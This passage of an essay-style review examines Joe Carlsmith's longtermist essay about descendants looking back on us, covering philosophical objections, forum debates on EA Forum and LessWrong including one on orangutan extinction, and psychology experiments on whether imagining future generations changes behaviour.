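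Puri's reply doesn't defend longtermism, though. Puri argues that longtermism requires people to judge from no particular point of view, and that it then has only impersonal principles to offer someone who accepts the reasoning but still asks why they should bother. That person resembles Carlsmith's reader who believes the facts and says "meh". Carlsmith tries to reach them with a poem about a ferry and a tree shrinking back into its seed, so longtermists have something besides principles to offer. It probably wouldn't satisfy Puri, who wants to know why the interests of far-future people have authority over us, since a moving scene might get someone to act without explaining that.

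### Posterity as a judge

The descendants Carlsmith imagines do profoundly good things because he stipulates that they do. Some effective altruists doubt that a long human future would be so good. Humanity still commits genocide, lets millions of people die of hunger and keeps billions of animals in factory farms, while most people who could afford to help do very little. Extreme poverty has fallen and people live longer, but those trends may not continue, and someone who gives great weight to farmed animals may deny that the world has improved at all. People with these doubts can care about making the future good without caring much whether it is long or big.

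Carlsmith replies to these doubters that wiser people *could* make a better future, but this doesn't show whether they would. If a long future has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being equally bad, its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the value of the good outcome. If the chances were equal, the expected value would be zero. Preventing extinction would then be worth doing only for the sake of people alive now or soon, and improving the long future would matter more than ensuring that there is one.

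Other writers have used posterity to warn us about our own conduct. The philosopher Evan Williams argues that we are probably unknowingly taking part in a moral catastrophe. Past societies did terrible things that most of their members accepted, such as slavery, and we have little reason to think ours is different. There are also many separate ways to go wrong. If there were twenty independent possibilities, each with a 5% chance of being real, the chance of at least one being real would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

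In an earlier interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, discussed the possibility that our descendants will see us as moral monsters. The movement's introductory course includes an exercise in which participants write to someone in the past who was complicit in a serious wrong.

We are the posterity of slave owners, and we condemn them for real mistakes. Someone who writes a letter to a slave owner knows what the slave owner is getting wrong, and can then ask what a letter from the future would accuse the writer of. The answer might be something the writer had never thought of as wrong. Carlsmith instead asks his readers whether they feel what they already believe, and his scene gives them no reason to change those beliefs.

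The argument from past error gives us reason to suspect that we are doing something terrible, but it doesn't show what it is. Our descendants might condemn us for factory farming, for neglecting the poor, or for neglecting future generations. They could also be wrong, so even an accurate prediction of their verdict wouldn't settle who was right.

Carlsmith's kinder descendants fit his views about motivation. In the 80,000 Hours interview he criticises the thought experiment comparing failing to give to charity with leaving a child to drown. He thinks it works largely by making people think they are bad, and that guilt is an unhealthy basis for helping others. But he also says that people sometimes are behaving badly and need to be able to notice it. Descendants who only encourage us do little to help us notice. A longtermist who was badly wrong about what matters could read the essay, feel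 recognised, and carry on without noticing the mistake.

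## How readers responded, and whether similar exercises change behaviour

Carlsmith's essay had a warm but modest reception. It has 102 karma (a score based on readers' votes) and 13 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ten of the comments belong to a debate about animal extinction. The other three are mainly about the essay, and all praise it.

JP Addison loved the post but singled out the worry that huge numbers distort moral reasoning. Addison called this "an important crux for longtermism" and wanted more attempts to explore it.

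A reader called niklas found the essay beautifully written. MichaelA, commenting four weeks after publication, found the prose moving but "got nothing out of the quoted poems". MichaelA also copied the passage in which the descendants' eyes meet ours into a separate thread of quotations that inspire people to help others.

None of the three says they were indifferent before reading. People who read long posts on this forum are likely to care about the future already, so their praise is weak evidence of how the post would affect a reader who believes the facts and says "meh".

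### Should longtermists protect orangutans?

Erich Grunewald started the long debate by asking why, if humanity deserves protection because it may be near the start of a very long history, other species don't deserve it too, especially since many are in far more danger. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees only four to thirteen million years ago, while the future Carlsmith imagines lasts for billions. Nobody knows what the western black rhinoceros might have become in a billion years if people hadn't killed them all. Grunewald suggested that perhaps we should worry about orangutan extinction at least half as much as our own.

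Jack Malde, a utilitarian, replied that human extinction is worse than the extinction of other animals because humans could settle the stars, live better than anyone can now imagine and perhaps end the suffering of wild animals. In an earlier post, he had argued that the extinction of other animals would be good. His reasons were that it isn't clear their lives are worth living, that people exploit them easily, and that terrible animal suffering could become a permanent part of the future. He also argued that humans could take their place and probably have a greater capacity for well-being.

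Grunewald asked, "Good for whom?" Pigs love rooting around in straw, which does nothing for us, and an orangutan's life may matter as much to the orangutan as ours do to us. Grunewald, who isn't a utilitarian, doubted that anyone can compare such goods across species. It also seemed unfair to Grunewald to make animals miserable and then count their misery as a reason for them to disappear. And a civilisation wise enough to end a species painlessly could probably protect it from exploitation instead.

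Grunewald thought orangutans might themselves care whether they go extinct, since they spend so much of their lives finding mates and producing offspring. Another commenter, antimonyanthony, replied that this behaviour shows only that they care about doing things that help them and their relatives survive and reproduce.

The two sides moved closer to agreement. Grunewald granted that a utilitarian who believed humans have a greater capacity for well-being should probably agree with Malde. Malde admitted being "actually quite unsure" about trying to make animals other than factory-farmed ones go extinct, given the practical difficulties and side effects. MichaelA thought Malde was too confident that animals' lives are bad, but agreed that human actions and values should be the priority for now, partly for the animals' sake.

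The debate soon turned to animal welfare, but Grunewald's first question challenges Carlsmith's assumption that no other species would have built a comparable future if humanity had died out. Suppose humanity has a one in ten chance of extinction, and orangutans, if they outlived us, would have a one in a thousand chance of founding a civilisation as long-lived as ours would have been. Their survival would then be worth one ten-thousandth of the future, or 10^12 of the 10^16 lives in Carlsmith's Earth-bound estimate.

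These probabilities are invented, and the real ones may be far lower. A catastrophe that killed every human might also kill every orangutan, and even if it didn't, another species might do just as well in the orangutans' place. But someone who argues for protecting humanity by multiplying small probabilities by the value of enormous futures can't refuse to make the same calculation for other apes.

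### Objections on LessWrong

On LessWrong, readers argued more with the picture of the future. One took the idea of being watched further than Carlsmith does, and suggested that if some people alive today benefit from radical life extension, an advanced society might extract longtermists' memories, with their consent, as historical records. This commenter had occasionally imagined future people seeing through the commenter's own eyes.

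Another reader objected to the descendants' remark that history "almost didn't happen". The reader argued that there are many versions of Earth across a multiverse, and that in most of them the great future never came about. Future people would have enough knowledge and computing power to work out the proportions, so they could give a probability where Carlsmith has only "almost". But even in a multiverse, whether most versions failed would depend on how high the risk was.

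A third reader found it hard to imagine a future in which intelligent beings don't spread across the universe. But if they do, the reader reasoned, other species should have spread already, and our telescopes show no sign of this. The reader concluded that "the rules may not be what they appear", especially since modern physics is younger than some people now alive.

Carlsmith's largest numbers of future people require that no other civilisation has already taken the space, so it is partly good news for him that we see no signs of one. We would expect this if intelligent life were extremely rare. But we would also expect it if civilisations usually destroyed themselves or couldn't travel between stars, and in either of those cases his galactic future would be much less likely.

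The same reader called the future "stupidly grim" if people still die at 100. The reader argued that the universe ends for each person at death, so what civilisation achieves means nothing to them personally. Carlsmith uses 100 years only to convert a population into a number of lives, not to predict how long people will live. If people lived longer, there would be fewer of them, each with more time. People with ordinary lifespans already write wills and plant slow-growing trees, so they evidently care what happens after they die.

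### A film and a grateful posterity

The best evidence that Carlsmith's image can reach someone like his intended reader is a two-minute video by Michel Justen. Justen discovered *Crossing Brooklyn Ferry* through the essay, happened to visit New York a few weeks later, and made the video, which combines the poem and Carlsmith's audio with scenes from Brooklyn. He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 9 April 2024 as *Sharing Reality with Walt Whitman*. The post has 76 karma and four comments.

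One commenter often found it hard to connect emotionally with longtermist ideas "despite seeing their rational appeal", and said the video helped. Another was close to tears and found the video more moving than the same passage in writing, so some of the effect came from the footage. Neither commenter mentioned doing anything differently as a result.

A forum user called JKM responded to a similar image without mentioning Carlsmith. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill imagines our great-great-grandchildren looking back and thanking us. Ord's idea of a partnership across the generations had not moved JKM, who thought that nobody can do anything for the dead. JKM found gratitude from descendants much more motivating, though they wondered if this was "the selfish side of me coming out", and suggested making it the standard way to present longtermism.

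That post has 17 karma and one comment, from someone who had tried to capture the same feeling in a short story. The commenter added that people have different motives, and that some like knowing they have done their duty.

There is little sign that Carlsmith's essay reached a wide audience. One large online reading list on longtermism recommends his talk *Orienting towards the long-term future* but not the essay.

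### Do people care about extinction once they think about the future?

Readers who comment on an essay have chosen to read it, whereas experimenters can assign people at random to think about the future or not, and then compare the two groups. Each experiment below tested some part of what Carlsmith asks readers to do, though none used his scene.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* by Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) is the study closest in time scale to Carlsmith's essay. Its 2,507 participants came from the British and American public and from British universities. They compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people think extinction is the worst of the three. Participants also judged which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dead or that between 80% dead and extinction. Someone who cares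 mainly about the lost future should choose the second, because humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe.

In the British public sample, fewer than a quarter of people chose the second without further prompting. About half did when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters did when told that humanity, if it survived, would go on to a very long and far better future.

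This is encouraging for Carlsmith because it suggests that many people overlook the future rather than dismiss it, and that their judgement changes when someone draws their attention to it. But a plain description was enough to change their judgement, and participants didn't have to imagine descendants looking back. They also only had to answer a question, without giving anything up.

### Experiments that asked for more

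In *Overcoming the Distance*, Pahl and Bauer (2013) had some participants take the perspective of a future person living with the effects of environmental damage, and had others stay detached. Those who took the person's perspective reported stronger intentions to protect the environment and engaged more with information about it.

Pahl and Bauer's participants had an easier imaginative task than Carlsmith's readers by a wide margin, because the person they imagined is recognisably human and suffers from damage we are doing now. The emotion also differs, since they felt for a victim, while the descendants Carlsmith imagines are flourishing and need no sympathy.

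In *How Will I Be Remembered?*, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) appealed to the motive that JKM suspected was selfish. They recruited 312 Americans and asked half of them to write about how they wanted future generations to remember them. All the participants could then give an environmental charity part of a $10 bonus they might receive. Those who had written about their legacy gave about a dollar more on average.

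Here people gave up money, or at least the chance of it, but within minutes of the writing task. A personal legacy also covers a much shorter time than Carlsmith's scene. People can hope that their grandchildren, or perhaps a town, will remember them, but can't seriously expect it of people living billions of years from now. The descendants Carlsmith imagines also don't single anyone out by name.

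Researchers in a Japanese programme called Future Design ask some participants to represent future generations. In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Kamijo, Komiya, Mifune and colleagues had groups of three choose between taking more money for themselves and leaving more for later groups. When one member was assigned to speak for future generations, 60% of groups chose to leave more, compared with 28% of groups without such a member.

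The town of Yahaba has tried something similar with real policy by asking some residents to plan as if they were living there in 2060. This comes closer to Carlsmith's reversal of viewpoint than writing a letter or an essay about one's legacy does. But the residents looked back only about 45 years, at a town they knew. Players in the laboratory game knew exactly how their choice would affect the next group. People trying to prevent extinction don't know exactly how their choices will affect future generations, and they can't bargain with an imagined descendant.

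The largest test gives the most reason for caution about whether such exercises change behaviour. *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Vlasceanu, Doell, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven short exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. In one, participants wrote to a child they knew, who would read the letter as an adult, about what they were doing to keep the planet habitable. This raised support for climate policies by only 2.6%, the largest increase from any of the eleven exercises.

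The researchers also gave participants a tedious task that paid for real trees. None of the eleven exercises made people do more of it, and several made them do less. The legacy experiment measured donations, so this wasn't an exact repeat, but the result is a reason not to expect much from a few minutes of writing when the action takes effort.

The benefits were also largely limited to people who weren't sceptical about climate change. That fits Carlsmith's suspicion that his image may not work for everyone, but it doesn't rule out an effect on his intended reader. On this evidence, such a reader might care slightly more without acting on it.

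Carlsmith doesn't ask the reader to do anything in particular. An introductory course from EA NUS, an effective altruism group at the National University of Singapore, has an exercise that is less stirring than his image of a tree that fills the sky, but much more practical. Participants work out what they could achieve by giving 10% of their lifetime income to each of three charities, then choose one to receive an imaginary $1,000.

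To test Carlsmith's idea directly, researchers could recruit people who already accept Ord's picture of the future. Half would read the essay, and half would read a plain account of the same facts. A year later, the researchers would compare how much each group had donated, or what work its members had taken up.
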